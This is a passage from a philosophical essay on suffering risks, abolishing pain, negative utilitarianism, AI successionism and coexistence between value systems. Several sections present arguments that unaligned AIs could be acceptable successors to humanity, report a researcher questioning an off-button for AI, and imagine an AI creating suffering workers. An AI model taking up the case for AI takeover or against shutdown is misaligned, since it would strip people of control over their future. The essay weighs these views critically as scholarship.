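There could be far more suffering if civilisations spread through space. Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. Even if only a tiny fraction of those minds were miserable, they could outnumber all the people who have ever lived.

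This suffering could happen without anyone wanting it. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligent AI that did not care about suffering might therefore build vast numbers of worker programs that could suffer. It might also run simulations of conscious people for research and delete them afterwards.

An AI with benevolent aims might still create workers that suffer. Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI that follows classical utilitarianism and accepts an estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. If workers that suffer were quicker to design than workers that do not, the AI might decide to create the suffering workers rather than wait.

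Sotala and Gloor argue that nearly all plausible value systems give people a reason to prevent s-risks. Classical utilitarians want to avoid suffering unless it is needed for greater happiness. People who believe in rights will object to trapping a mind in inescapable agony. People who value knowledge, friendship or achievement also have a reason, since minds in agony are unlikely to have much of these.

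The agreement ends when a measure would make astronomical suffering less likely but human extinction more likely. Sotala and Gloor therefore recommend that people with different values work together on measures that reduce one of these risks without increasing the other. This advice is sensible and does not require anyone to give up their values.

But the agreement covers the values that people on Earth tend to hold, and may not extend to radically alien ones. A paperclip maximizer would have no interest in preventing suffering, except perhaps as part of a bargain. The Babyeaters would themselves be a suffering risk even if they were peaceful, honest and generous to their neighbours, because every planet they settled would add to the number of children eaten.

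### Would a painless life be worth living?

Yudkowsky's *Serious Stories* starts from a puzzle about fiction. Stories in which everything goes right are unbearable to read, and the stories people consider great are mostly tragedies. He once concluded that no author could set a story in a perfect world, and later wondered whether this was a sign that nobody would want to live in one either.

He acknowledges the obvious reply that good stories and good lives are different. Most people go years without being shot at by assassins and do not feel that their lives are emptier for it. Perhaps stories need only effort, and pain is the easiest way to make effort matter. Or tragedies may seem greater because human brains register pain more strongly than pleasure. A novice can cause agony with one kick, while equally intense pleasure takes skill and time, if it is possible at all. In that case the fault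 is in the brain, and one remedy would be to make pleasure stronger.

George Orwell, whom Yudkowsky quotes, thought that people could imagine happiness only as a contrast, like a goose dinner for a poor family. This suggests that if the worst pains disappeared, lesser ones would take their place. Yudkowsky doubts this because, as far as he knows, people born without pain do not find insufficient pleasure intolerable.

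He is still drawn to a compromise he calls "the path of courage". It would remove the pain that grinds people down and destroys them, but keep broken legs and broken hearts and make people strong enough to bear them. He fears that if designers delete too many large parts of human nature, the rest may collapse into something that merely maximises pleasure.

Yudkowsky is not confident about this either. A child who grew up on the path of courage, and knew of cancer and slavery only from history books, might regard heartbreak as the next evil to abolish. He says he doesn't know whether *Romeo and Juliet* would eventually mean nothing to anyone, or whether there would then be any point in delaying the last step.

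Pearce would say that this hesitation is a bias towards whatever already exists. On a companion page, also called *Reprogramming Predators*, BLTC imagines that humans discover an alien civilisation whose members feel nothing worse than lesser degrees of bliss. Almost nobody would urge the aliens to bring back pain, which suggests that we do not think pain makes life better. But someone who shares Cohen's conservatism could consistently leave both worlds alone, because both species have built good lives, with or without pain, and each might lose something by changing.

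Pain that people value is harder for Pearce to argue against than pain they only tolerate. Marathon runners want the race to be hard. A widow may refuse a pill that would end her grief because she thinks her husband's death ought to hurt. It would be arrogant to tell her she is wrong about what is good for her, and making pain optional for adults would respect her wishes. Her reasons do not apply to a baby with meningitis, who learns nothing from the pain and would choose not to feel it. Pearce adds that animals cannot turn their suffering into art or personal growth, so most defences of human pain do not apply to them.

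The widow's objection resembles the one Robert Nozick raised with his experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people want to do things, not just feel that they have done them, and that they also want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not.

Critics reply that some of this reluctance is attachment to a familiar life. If you learned that you had always been in the machine and knew nothing about your real life, you might well choose to stay. Even if Nozick is right, his example mainly challenges the claim that nothing matters except how experiences feel, and it does not show that any experience should be painful. A person can want to live in the real world and also want to be free of pain. The Superhappies and Pearce's cheerful descendants would still have real friends and make real discoveries.

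The example does suggest a narrower worry about losing grief. Grief is partly a recognition that someone irreplaceable has gone, so a man who feels wonderful at his daughter's funeral seems to have missed something. Pearce can reply that the man would feel much less wonderful than usual, and that this drop would carry the same information. But it is unclear whether a drop from ecstasy to contentment would still be grief. If it wouldn't, then by abolishing suffering we would lose something valuable, even if nobody afterwards could miss it.

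### Why not simply end all life?

The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is that it seems to oblige anyone who could painlessly kill everyone to do so, since this would prevent all future suffering on Earth. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made this argument in 1955, and R. N. Smart published an English version three years later. The objection applies even to a paradise where the only suffering left is mild and brief.

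Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism faces a similar objection. Suppose the world contains 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, and someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with beings who would have 1,300 units of happiness and 300 of suffering. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 900 to 1,000, so classical utilitarianism requires the replacement. Negative utilitarianism forbids it because suffering would triple.

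He finds the classical version more objectionable. People sometimes accept killing to prevent something terrible, as when a police officer shoots a man who is about to murder others, but few accept killing to make room for happier people. Defenders of either version can reply that mass killing would hardly ever have the best results. Animals that suffer might evolve again after a massacre, and anyone planning one would lose the benefits of cooperating with others.

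Knutsson makes a good case that classical utilitarians should stop using this objection as a reason to prefer their own theory. But he claims only that the two theories are equally vulnerable to it, so both may be wrong. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed can reject both.

In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to repair negative utilitarianism by counting frustrated needs instead of only suffering. These include the need not to suffer and the need not to have one's autonomy "dwarfed". When relieving some individuals would frustrate others, the theory requires a fuller ethical analysis, so there is no automatic duty to kill everyone. This also leaves the Babyeater case undecided, because rescuing the children would frustrate the adults.

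The objection matters here because the argument is supposed to favour changing minds over destroying them. Negative utilitarianism alone gives no reason to prefer a reformed Babyeater civilisation to a dead planet, since neither contains any suffering. Anyone who prefers the reformed civilisation must care about something besides suffering, such as the Babyeaters' happiness or their right to live.

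### Ending suffering without changing values

Removing the values that tolerate suffering wouldn't necessarily end it. Everybody could hate cancer and people would still die of it in pain. Suffering can also end without changing people's basic aims. Most people who buy meat from factory farms want cheap meat, not animal suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite the argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy", so if meat grown from cells became cheaper, people could switch to it for the price and factory farms could close.

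The Babyeaters might have similar options. They could breed children who felt no pain, which would end the agony but not the killing. Many people would still object, because a child who dies painlessly loses the rest of its life. Someone could instead secretly replace the children with lifelike imitations that felt nothing. The adults would keep their values without knowing that they were no longer acting on them. If they found out, they could object, as Nozick would, that they had wanted to make the sacrifice, not just to feel as if they had.

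Much depends on what exactly the Babyeaters value. If they value overcoming their love for a child, that may require a real loss, but not the child's month of agony afterwards. They might agree to end the agony if someone showed them how.

Suppose instead that a species valued the agony itself. No painless substitute would satisfy its members, so others would have to restrain them, deceive them or change what they wanted. Restraint would protect the victims, but it might leave the members frustrated and miserable for as long as they were restrained. Someone who cared only about reducing suffering would then have a reason to change the members' minds even after the victims were safe.

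## Letting successors take over

Pearce and the Superhappies would alter existing minds without replacing them. Successionists would go further and let other minds, usually artificial ones, take over the future from humans.

People who defend replacement can mean very different things. The weakest claim is that a world run by successors would be better than a world with nobody in it. A stronger one is that replacement would be acceptable, so people would have no great reason to regret it if it happened. The strongest is that replacement is worth seeking even if humans could keep control. Suppose a future under human control would be worth 100, a future under some successor 30, and an empty universe 0. The successor would be much better than extinction, but losing 70 of the 100 would hardly be acceptable, and it would be foolish to seek replacement.

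Whether successors could make up for the end of humanity also depends on why that end would be bad. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes two common explanations. Some philosophers think extinction would be bad because it would prevent a vast number of flourishing lives. Others think humanity is a valuable thing that people should conserve. Successors could supply the flourishing lives, but however wonderful they were, they could not conserve humanity.

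### Better lives than ours

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the planet's resources to artificial creatures that could have better lives than humans. Shiller holds that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a significantly better world if they can do so with a fairly small sacrifice. He thinks people may soon be able to create artificial creatures with any physical and psychological traits they choose.

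The harm has to be small, which rules out killing anyone. Presumably people would live out their lives without having children. If this made eight billion lives worse by 10 units each, and every later generation contained eight billion artificial creatures who were each 10 units better off than a human would have been, the first generation of successors would offset the loss, and every generation after that would be a gain.

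Shiller's argument barely supports human extinction. If artificial creatures got 50% more wellbeing out of the same resources, a planet worth 100 with humans on it would be worth 150 with them instead. Letting humans keep 1% of the planet would lower that only to 149.5. Even a weak reason to keep some humans, such as loyalty or variety, could outweigh the lost half unit. At most, Shiller's premises show that successors should have nearly everything, which is still a radical conclusion.

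*What Justifies a Future with Humans in It?*, an article in the same journal, *Bioethics*, also casts doubt on humanity's claim to continue. It argues that human life may have distinctive goods, but that these goods cannot themselves be reasons to perpetuate them. Beneficence might even permit human extinction if our descendants could enjoy greater goods. The article still holds that it is morally desirable to prevent catastrophes that would cut short good lives already being lived.

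### Deserving care and deserving power

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would make good successors. He calls an AI unaligned if it is not trying to do what its operators want.

Christiano distinguishes between an AI being a moral patient, meaning that its interests count for its own sake, and an AI wanting things that would be good if it got them. People easily confuse the two. A human tyrant is a moral patient, so it would be wrong to torture him, but nobody should be glad if he conquered the world. A machine that felt nothing could have good aims without being a moral patient, if it wanted to build a wonderful world for others.

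Christiano thinks that what an AI wants matters more for the long-run future than whether it can suffer. He worries that compassionate people will move from the sound claim that they should not mistreat AIs to believing that they should welcome whatever AIs choose to do. People who expect to welcome it often picture AIs as children who will spread through the universe and make their own strange kind of art. Christiano says an automated PepsiCo spreading and maximising its own strange kind of profit would be just as accurate a picture. Companies could also build AIs that are extremely good at seeming sympathetic, and then anyone who opposed handing the world to those AIs would look like a moral monster.

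He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth at least 90, far more than the successor worth 30.

Christiano guessed that if people failed to align an AI, its flourishing might make up for about a quarter of the value lost. He was very unsure of this guess, and said that more thought could lower it to zero or raise it above 90%.

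### Swapping planets

Christiano's argument that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors starts with the golden rule. He would hesitate to let the people of Earth harm the people of Alpha Centauri for much the same reasons he would hesitate to let one country harm another. Humans may stand in a similar relation to an unaligned AI, except that they got here first and can decide whether it ever exists. If humans refuse to build it and run a serious risk of extinction instead, they may be treating it as they would not want aliens to treat them.

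Christiano then describes a much stranger scenario, in which engineers simulate a planet like Earth and rerun evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They then show its members the real world and hand that world over to them. The newcomers run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than we do, so they would soon overtake us, and they would have less to fear from ecological disaster. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own planet and get a new one inside or outside somebody else's simulation. Christiano thinks this would be much better for everyone than each facing a 10% chance of extinction.

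Selfish civilisations would spoil the arrangement by accepting a new planet and keeping the old one. So the engineers test each simulated civilisation and free only those that would make the same offer to others. If one in ten passes, the engineers need about ten attempts to find one. They also have a selfish reason to make the offer, because they might be in such a test themselves and would be freed only if they made it.

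Christiano admits that the plan is hopelessly impractical. Readers found other problems. The engineers would have to predict how simulated people would treat their own simulated people, who would face the same choice in turn, and a computer cannot run the whole chain. A civilisation might also behave generously because it suspected a test. Rerunning evolution might recreate hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering, and would leave the engineers responsible for nine civilisations that failed for every one that passed. Christiano suggests predicting a civilisation's choices from small groups of its members, which would reduce this harm but not eliminate it.

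One reader asked whether the argument counts the golden rule twice, once as concern for aliens and again as a policy that is beneficial because others follow it. Christiano replied that if the policy explains the intuition, the intuition is weaker evidence that aliens matter to him for their own sake.

Though odd, the case makes it hard to insist that every unaligned successor would be a disaster. A civilisation that evolved much as ours did, but in a world where planets were 10% smaller, would not be worth less for that reason. Some readers objected that such a civilisation would be good only because its values resembled ours. They have a point, so the case supports only a limited conclusion. A successor can be worth having without serving humans, but it may still need to have much in common with them.

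Even then, Christiano regards an unaligned successor as a plan B. People who build an aligned AI can think for longer and choose a different successor later, but they cannot take back control once they have given it away.

### Three reasons to care about humanity's future

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, argued that the value of alignment depends on which of three things people care about.

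| What matters | Aligning AI with human preferences | Delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| The total wellbeing of all minds | Unclear, perhaps about neutral | Unclear, perhaps about neutral |
| The survival of the human species | Clearly valuable | Clearly valuable if AI threatens the species at all |
| People alive now or soon | Clearly valuable | Probably harmful if the risk of extinction is below about one in three |

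Total utilitarians have no reason to favour human preferences just because they are human. They would want AIs to be aligned if that made a future full of happy, conscious minds more likely, and Barnett sees only weak reasons to think it would. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was an extremely primitive flatworm, so the two probably became conscious separately. This suggests that consciousness may well arise in any sophisticated mind. Even paperclip maximizers might enjoy making paperclips, as some people enjoy owning an expensive watch.

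Humans are not reliable utilitarians either. They breed billions of animals to eat them, and they spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. AIs that learned from human writing might adopt human moral ideas without picking up all of these habits.

A commenter replied with a toy model. Of a million possible values, humans hold a thousand, and utilitarianism is one of them. If humans keep control, utilitarianism gets one thousandth of the influence. An unaligned AI would hold a thousand values drawn at random, so the chance that they include utilitarianism is one in a thousand, and its expected influence falls to one millionth. Barnett answered that by this reasoning people should also fear their grandchildren, who will hold different values. The commenter said that he did fear them somewhat, but that he shares far more with future humans than with an AI.

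The model's large number depends on the random draw. If learning from human writing gave the AI even a 50% chance of keeping utilitarianism, utilitarianism's expected influence would fall by only half.

Another commenter objected to Barnett's view, arguing that most value may come from those who deliberately create the best possible lives, however few they are. Suppose that ordinary activity produces 1 unit of value per unit of resources, and deliberate altruism 1,000. A civilisation that devoted 1% of its resources to altruism would get ten times as much value from that 1% as from everything else. Whether any of the successors were altruists would then matter far more than whether they enjoyed their work. Barnett replied that he saw no reason why the happiness a mind pursues for itself should be less intense than the happiness altruists create, and that AIs might be more altruistic than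 humans. Nobody in the exchange had good evidence about what future AIs would want.

Barnett considers it speciesist to preserve the human species for its own sake. He thinks extinction would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die, and he points out that without radical life extension they will all die anyway, over several decades. He notes that someone who put the species first might delay a cure for ageing by a century, letting billions of people die, to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

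His case against delay relies on what people alive today could gain. He cites models by the economist Chad Jones, in some of which a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth taking in exchange for enormous wealth. In models where extra wealth soon stops making people much better off, the acceptable risk is far smaller, unless AI also lengthens lives, which could justify large risks. Someone who has 40 years left, and could have 400 if all went well, could accept an even chance of immediate death and still expect 200 years on average.

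But this compares building AI now with never building it. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If AI would cure ageing, about that share of people would lose their chance of a very long life if it were delayed by a year. So a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would benefit people alive today, on average. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could be worthwhile if it made AI much safer, but doubts that it would. By this arithmetic, a smaller gain in safety would be enough to justify a year's pause.

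### The worthy successor

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in the 1980s. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, makes the same comparison. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button that turned their child off if it did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." He may be right about that, but parents can reject such a button without agreeing to let their children kill them.

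At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. But "natural" does not imply "desirable". In Yudkowsky's novella, for example, evolution produced the Babyeaters. The technologist Jaron Lanier told the *Wall Street Journal* that few people hold such views but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence".

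The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella argues that the purpose of building advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor". In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium Faggella organised on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further, and could feel kinds of bliss and create forms of value that humans cannot imagine.

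The guests, who included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, did not all want the same thing. Some were transhumanists, who hope to keep some version of humanity going by improving it. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans, and expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived, reasoning that the human spirit would live on in AIs because they have learned from human writing. But a mind can learn from human writing what people cared about without caring about it. For example, an AI that could explain every line of a love letter might still not value love.

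Vox reports that people at the symposium applauded Faggella loudly. Samuel replies, much as Bernard Williams did, that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to us. That gives humans a reason to resist being replaced, but the successors might be just as valuable to themselves. Samuel also concedes that humanists have not yet said what they want the species to become, although it has always been changing. Farming, for example, reshaped the human jaw.

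Other writers think the word "successionism" covers too little. Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people in Silicon Valley who reject AI successors still want posthumans to replace our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. In October 2026 Musk, who had defended humanity against Page at that party, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humans. Connor Williams (2026) makes a similar accusation against effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can, in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry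 to Stop It*, and wants humanists to take the lead instead.

Some of the people these writers worry about are resigned to AI taking over rather than eager for it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome" but much better than everyone dying. Since he was comparing AI rule with extinction, his remark doesn't support seeking it.

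### What a successor would need

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander says he could take either side, depending on which AIs take over. In his optimistic story, AIs resemble science-fiction robots. They live peacefully alongside humans, then settle the galaxy together with some cyborgs while most humans stay on Earth or die out. They remember their ancestors fondly, argue about politics, and make art that would mean as little to us as *Ulysses* would to a caveman. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious paperclip maximizer kills everyone, breaks down the records of human history for their atoms, and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

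Alexander expects something in between, and lists what would make the difference:

- Consciousness. If it comes with any advanced information processing, successors will have it. If it needs something rarer, such as whatever human brain waves do, the universe might lose it forever, which he thinks could be a total loss.
- Individuality. He would more readily accept many distinct individuals than a single hive mind. Running millions of copies of one AI does not guarantee a society.
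- Art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Even a paperclip maximizer would study physics, since it helps with making paperclips. Music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, and ruthless optimisation could remove it.

The list has a human bias, most obviously in its emphasis on individuality. The Superhappies share their feelings so completely that they might do poorly on this, yet they are happy, kind and curious. Consciousness is harder to drop from the list, because a world run by something like Yudkowsky's unconscious optimiser would benefit nobody in it.

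People sometimes hope to avoid the choice by merging with AI. Alexander doubts this will happen by default, just as surgeons could implant swords in people's arms but nobody wants them to. Joining a brain to an AI would also mean rewiring the brain so much that it was unclear whose it was. A merged mind might not stay competitive with AI alone either. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing.

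Alexander might not accept even a successor with everything on the list. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and more advanced than us. If humans could defeat them with a clever trick, he thinks even Page would want to use it. Wanting to survive need not be speciesism, any more than it was racism for Native Americans to want to survive English colonisation. Alexander appeals to basic rights to life, liberty and property, and says that aliens who want to exterminate humanity are not as superior as they think.

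Humans may resist a violent successor, but successors could also take over peacefully. They could trade fairly and buy up most of the world over a century, leaving humans with less and less influence without violating anyone's property rights. Whether that would be acceptable depends on whether humans understood what they were giving up and still had a real chance to refuse.

### A better forest

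A critic on LessWrong distinguishes two things that successionists might give up. One is control, so that AIs rather than humans decide the world's future. The other is all human and animal experience, which would leave AIs with all the world's moral value. People can accept giving up some control without accepting the end of that experience. For example, incorruptible AIs might govern better than officials do while humans go on living their own lives.

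The critic compares successionists to someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones. This "Forest Successionist" promises more of whatever you say you like about the forest, such as the greenness, the smell or the birds. The critic worries, as Yudkowsky does about human values, that a designer who maximised the listed properties might ruin whatever the list left out.

The same goes for attempts to name the one thing that gives the universe value. If it is complexity, measured by how long a description something needs, random noise has the most value. If it is entropy, a measure of disorder, the best universe is a thinly spread gas, and if it is the opposite of entropy, the best is frozen and motionless. Faggella uses his own term, "potentia", for what he thinks ultimately matters, but the critic thinks this only hides the problem.

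Several readers thought the forest was a poor example. Loggers have felled 96% of the old redwoods on America's West Coast, so most forests there are already worse than they used to be. One reader described a forest better than any natural one, with redwood-sized trees that grew handholds and bore peaches, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, and bears that never attacked people. He wanted such a forest to exist, though not to replace every other forest. His example supports the modest successionist's case, because it shows that people can sometimes recognise an improvement without a complete definition of what they value, but it doesn't support replacing everything at once.

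The same reader imagined someone who, after years with a compassionate and poetic AI, would rather leave the world to it than to children of his own. He would be choosing an heir for ordinary reasons, not trying to maximise anything, so the critic's attack on bad definitions does not apply to him. He could still be wrong about what the AI was like, and his choice would not bind other people.

The critic proposes a kind of territoriality, in which people may defend their place in the universe without proving that they deserve it. A reader objected that AIs could be territorial too, and would probably win. Another said he felt no closer to humans living 10,000 years from now than to AIs living then, because he didn't expect either to share his values. A defender of Faggella said the real question is what kind of process should shape the future, not whether humans or AIs should be in charge.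 That is a reasonable question, but humans could spend centuries considering it if nothing replaces them first.

### If aliens would use the space

Successors might also be aliens. If aliens settled the galaxies that humans had left empty, the loss from human extinction would depend on what they did there. In the table, a human future is worth 100, and the chance that aliens would settle those galaxies is 50%, as in Forethought's estimate.

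| Value of the aliens' future | Expected value after human extinction | Loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| −50 | −25 | 125 |

The second row follows from Forethought's assumption that aliens would do as well as humans, and the fourth follows from Yudkowsky's view. The last row covers civilisations like the Babyeaters.

It is hard to choose between the rows. The aliens who get furthest might be those who care most about expansion, which gives us little reason to think their other values are good. They might also have built machines that replaced them, in which case those successors would reach our galaxy instead. But a civilisation able to cross the space between galaxies must have survived its own dangerous inventions, which suggests at least some ability to cooperate.

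The possibility of aliens makes artificial successors look worse. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave the galaxies free for others, but an AI that killed everyone might spread and take them. If aliens would do as well as humans, extinction by asteroid has an expected value of 50, so an AI whose future was worth 30 would be worse. A successor can therefore be better than an empty universe and still be worse than human extinction without a successor. One of Christiano's readers similarly thought that an expansionist AI with no moral value would be much worse than humanity blowing itself up with nuclear weapons. Christiano's test also becomes stricter. If extinction is worth 50 instead of 0, his gamble is worth 95, so a good successor would have to be worth 95 as well.

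None of this makes extinction worth seeking. The table counts only what happens to distant galaxies and leaves out the deaths of eight billion people. Even in its first row, where aliens would do twice as well as humans, extinction gains nothing on average, because there is an even chance that no aliens come. If humanity survived and met such aliens, it could still let them have the galaxies.

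## Living alongside other values

If humans met a civilisation that could do more with the galaxies than they could, they could share the galaxies with it instead of keeping them all or giving them all away. Advocates of coexistence think neither side should change the other's values or displace it, even when each finds the other's aims pointless. They have to explain why a civilisation strong enough to do as it likes should hold back, and what it should do when the aims it tolerates harm someone.

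### Paperclips in the back garden

In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that decent people differ from paperclip maximizers both in what they want to make and in how they treat other agents. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky, who asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens. The aliens have something like factory farming, and Fridman would want their society to be very different. Yudkowsky granted that Fridman was presumably nice and would not slaughter the aliens while escaping.

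Carlsmith uses "niceness" to mean giving other agents' preferences some weight of their own. The aliens do not want to die, and that is a reason not to kill them, though other reasons could outweigh it. Fridman can give the aliens' preferences weight without coming to like their farms. He also does not have to satisfy everyone's preferences equally. Carlsmith rejects that requirement, partly because it would count the wishes of sadists.

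Carlsmith then imagines a human sect that arose in the 1960s. Its members are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, and they mainly want to spend their own money making paperclips, which they stack in boxes behind their houses. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors and Mormons. A "meddling preference", in Carlsmith's terms, is a wish to control what other people do with what is properly theirs. Anyone who ranks whole worlds as better or worse is likely to have such preferences, because a world includes what other people do with their own things.

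Suppose the sect is also cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and comes to own most of the economy through honest trade. Other people get richer too and keep large, secure gardens, but most of the reachable galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from murder or theft, and more like losing a race to settle empty land. People may compete hard in such a race, but it does not justify violence as an invasion would. He argues that the more differences in values people treat as grounds for violence, the more they must either fight or make everyone the same.

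The rules of this kind of coexistence are far from settled. Carlsmith asks when a thing becomes somebody's property, and whether a government could tax rich paperclip-lovers to help poor staple-lovers. The rules also aren't neutral between all values. Yudkowsky thinks niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures. So a policy of respecting other values itself expresses human values, and people may need power to defend it against minds that do not share it. Carlsmith adds that a world could follow the minimal rules, with no theft or lawbreaking, and still contain no love, joy or even consciousness. People who care about those things have to keep enough influence to preserve them.

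### Trading across a moral disagreement

Two civilisations that respect each other's boundaries may also gain by dealing with each other. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) describes exchanges made possible by the parties' different moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian for the sake of animals, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor and thinks that animals do not matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important, and neither has to change the other's mind.

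Trade can work even between opponents. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher is about to give the same amount to a campaign for gun control. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead.

The main obstacle is trust. Victoria has to know that Paul is keeping his promise, and also that he would not have given up meat anyway. Checks or a deposit can help with the first problem, but contracts can't solve the second. Ord notes that people with rigid rules against lying and promise-breaking make better partners than most consequentialists, who would think it right to break an unenforceable deal if their reputation would not suffer. Humanity did badly by this standard in *Three Worlds Collide*, where the Confessor stunned Akon because Akon would have kept his word.

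Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applies the idea to factions fighting over the whole future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if most habitats have to go. If each side values total victory at 100 and has an even chance of winning, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists may care most about large animals and species diversity, and much less about the number of insects. A compromise that let the welfarists remove the suffering animals the ecologists would miss least might guarantee each side 60.

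Dividing resources between different values works because each side can satisfy its most important wishes first, but this isn't true of all minds. Tomasik imagines an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would give this agent only a quarter of the maximum value, so it would rather fight for an even chance of getting all the matter, which is worth half the maximum.

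The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) supports a more general rule of helping people with other values when this requires little sacrifice, and stopping if they will not cooperate. Its example is a fair at which two clubs promote rival text editors, and each club thinks the other's editor is harmful. Each club scores 10 if both help to organise the fair, and 7.5 if both work only on their own stalls. If only one helps, it scores −2.5 and the other scores 20. A club scores higher by working on its stall whatever the other does, so both end up with 7.5. But if the fair takes place every year, a club that does not help one year can expect the same treatment the next, so helping becomes worthwhile.

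This reasoning is sound for neighbours of roughly equal strength, but much weaker for the Superhappies, who could take what they wanted from humans once and never need their help afterwards.

### What a bargain gives the weaker side

A simple model shows how much strength matters. Two civilisations negotiate over what humans want to keep. If a share x of it survives, humans gain x and the others gain 1 − x. Call what each side would get without a deal its fallback, h for humans and a for the others. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in which the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks:

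(x − h)(1 − x − a)

Suppose humans get a share x and the others get the rest. The Nash bargaining solution picks the x that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, each measured against what that side would get without a deal. If neither side would get anything without a deal, the product is x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.5. If the others could secure 0.6 by force and leave humans with nothing, the product is x(0.4 − x), which is largest at x = 0.2. War would destroy the remaining 0.4, so each side gains 0.2 by avoiding it.

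| What happens without a deal | Humans' fallback | Others' fallback | Share humans keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side gets anything | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The others seize 0.6 and war destroys the rest | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The others seize 0.6 and humans hold the rest | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The others seize everything | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Humans escape with 0.6 and the others get nothing | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

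In the third row, war destroys nothing, so a deal gives both sides exactly what they would have got by fighting. In the fourth, the stronger side has no reason to offer anything. Tomasik accepts that such bargains depend on power, or "might makes right", and sees no way to avoid this. His prediction may be correct, but it is no reason to call the result fair, since being able to seize something does not entitle anyone to it.

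The Superhappies were close to the fourth row, or believed they were. They had the power to change humans however they liked, so their offer to change themselves as well was generous.

But the Superhappies' offer was hardly a trade. In Ord's account, people trade freely only if each prefers the deal to the default, meaning what would happen without it. A robber who says "your money or your life" offers his victim something better than the alternative, but only because he created the alternative. The Superhappies' terms were good for humans compared with conquest, but so much worse than being left alone that a quarter of the crew killed themselves. Since threats should not count as part of the default, the offer was a form of conquest, though on unusually kind terms.

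Readers of *Three Worlds Collide* looked for better alternatives to its bargain. In the comments on the chapter *Three Worlds Decide*, where the bargain appears, one reader called it preposterously one-sided, because Superhappy jokes and art were worth nothing to humans. Another suggested switching off human pain by default and letting individuals turn it back on. A third wanted the crew to threaten to blow up the star where the species had met, cutting the Superhappies off from the Babyeaters, unless the Superhappies left humanity alone. The threat would have moved humans towards the last row, but it would also have used the Babyeater children as hostages, and the Superhappies might have destroyed the ship as soon as they heard it.

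The Superhappies' best defence is that human adults never had the right to bargain with children's pain. That would justify relieving the children's pain, but not abolishing adults' heartbreak, still less making adults eat infants.

### Dividing the cosmos

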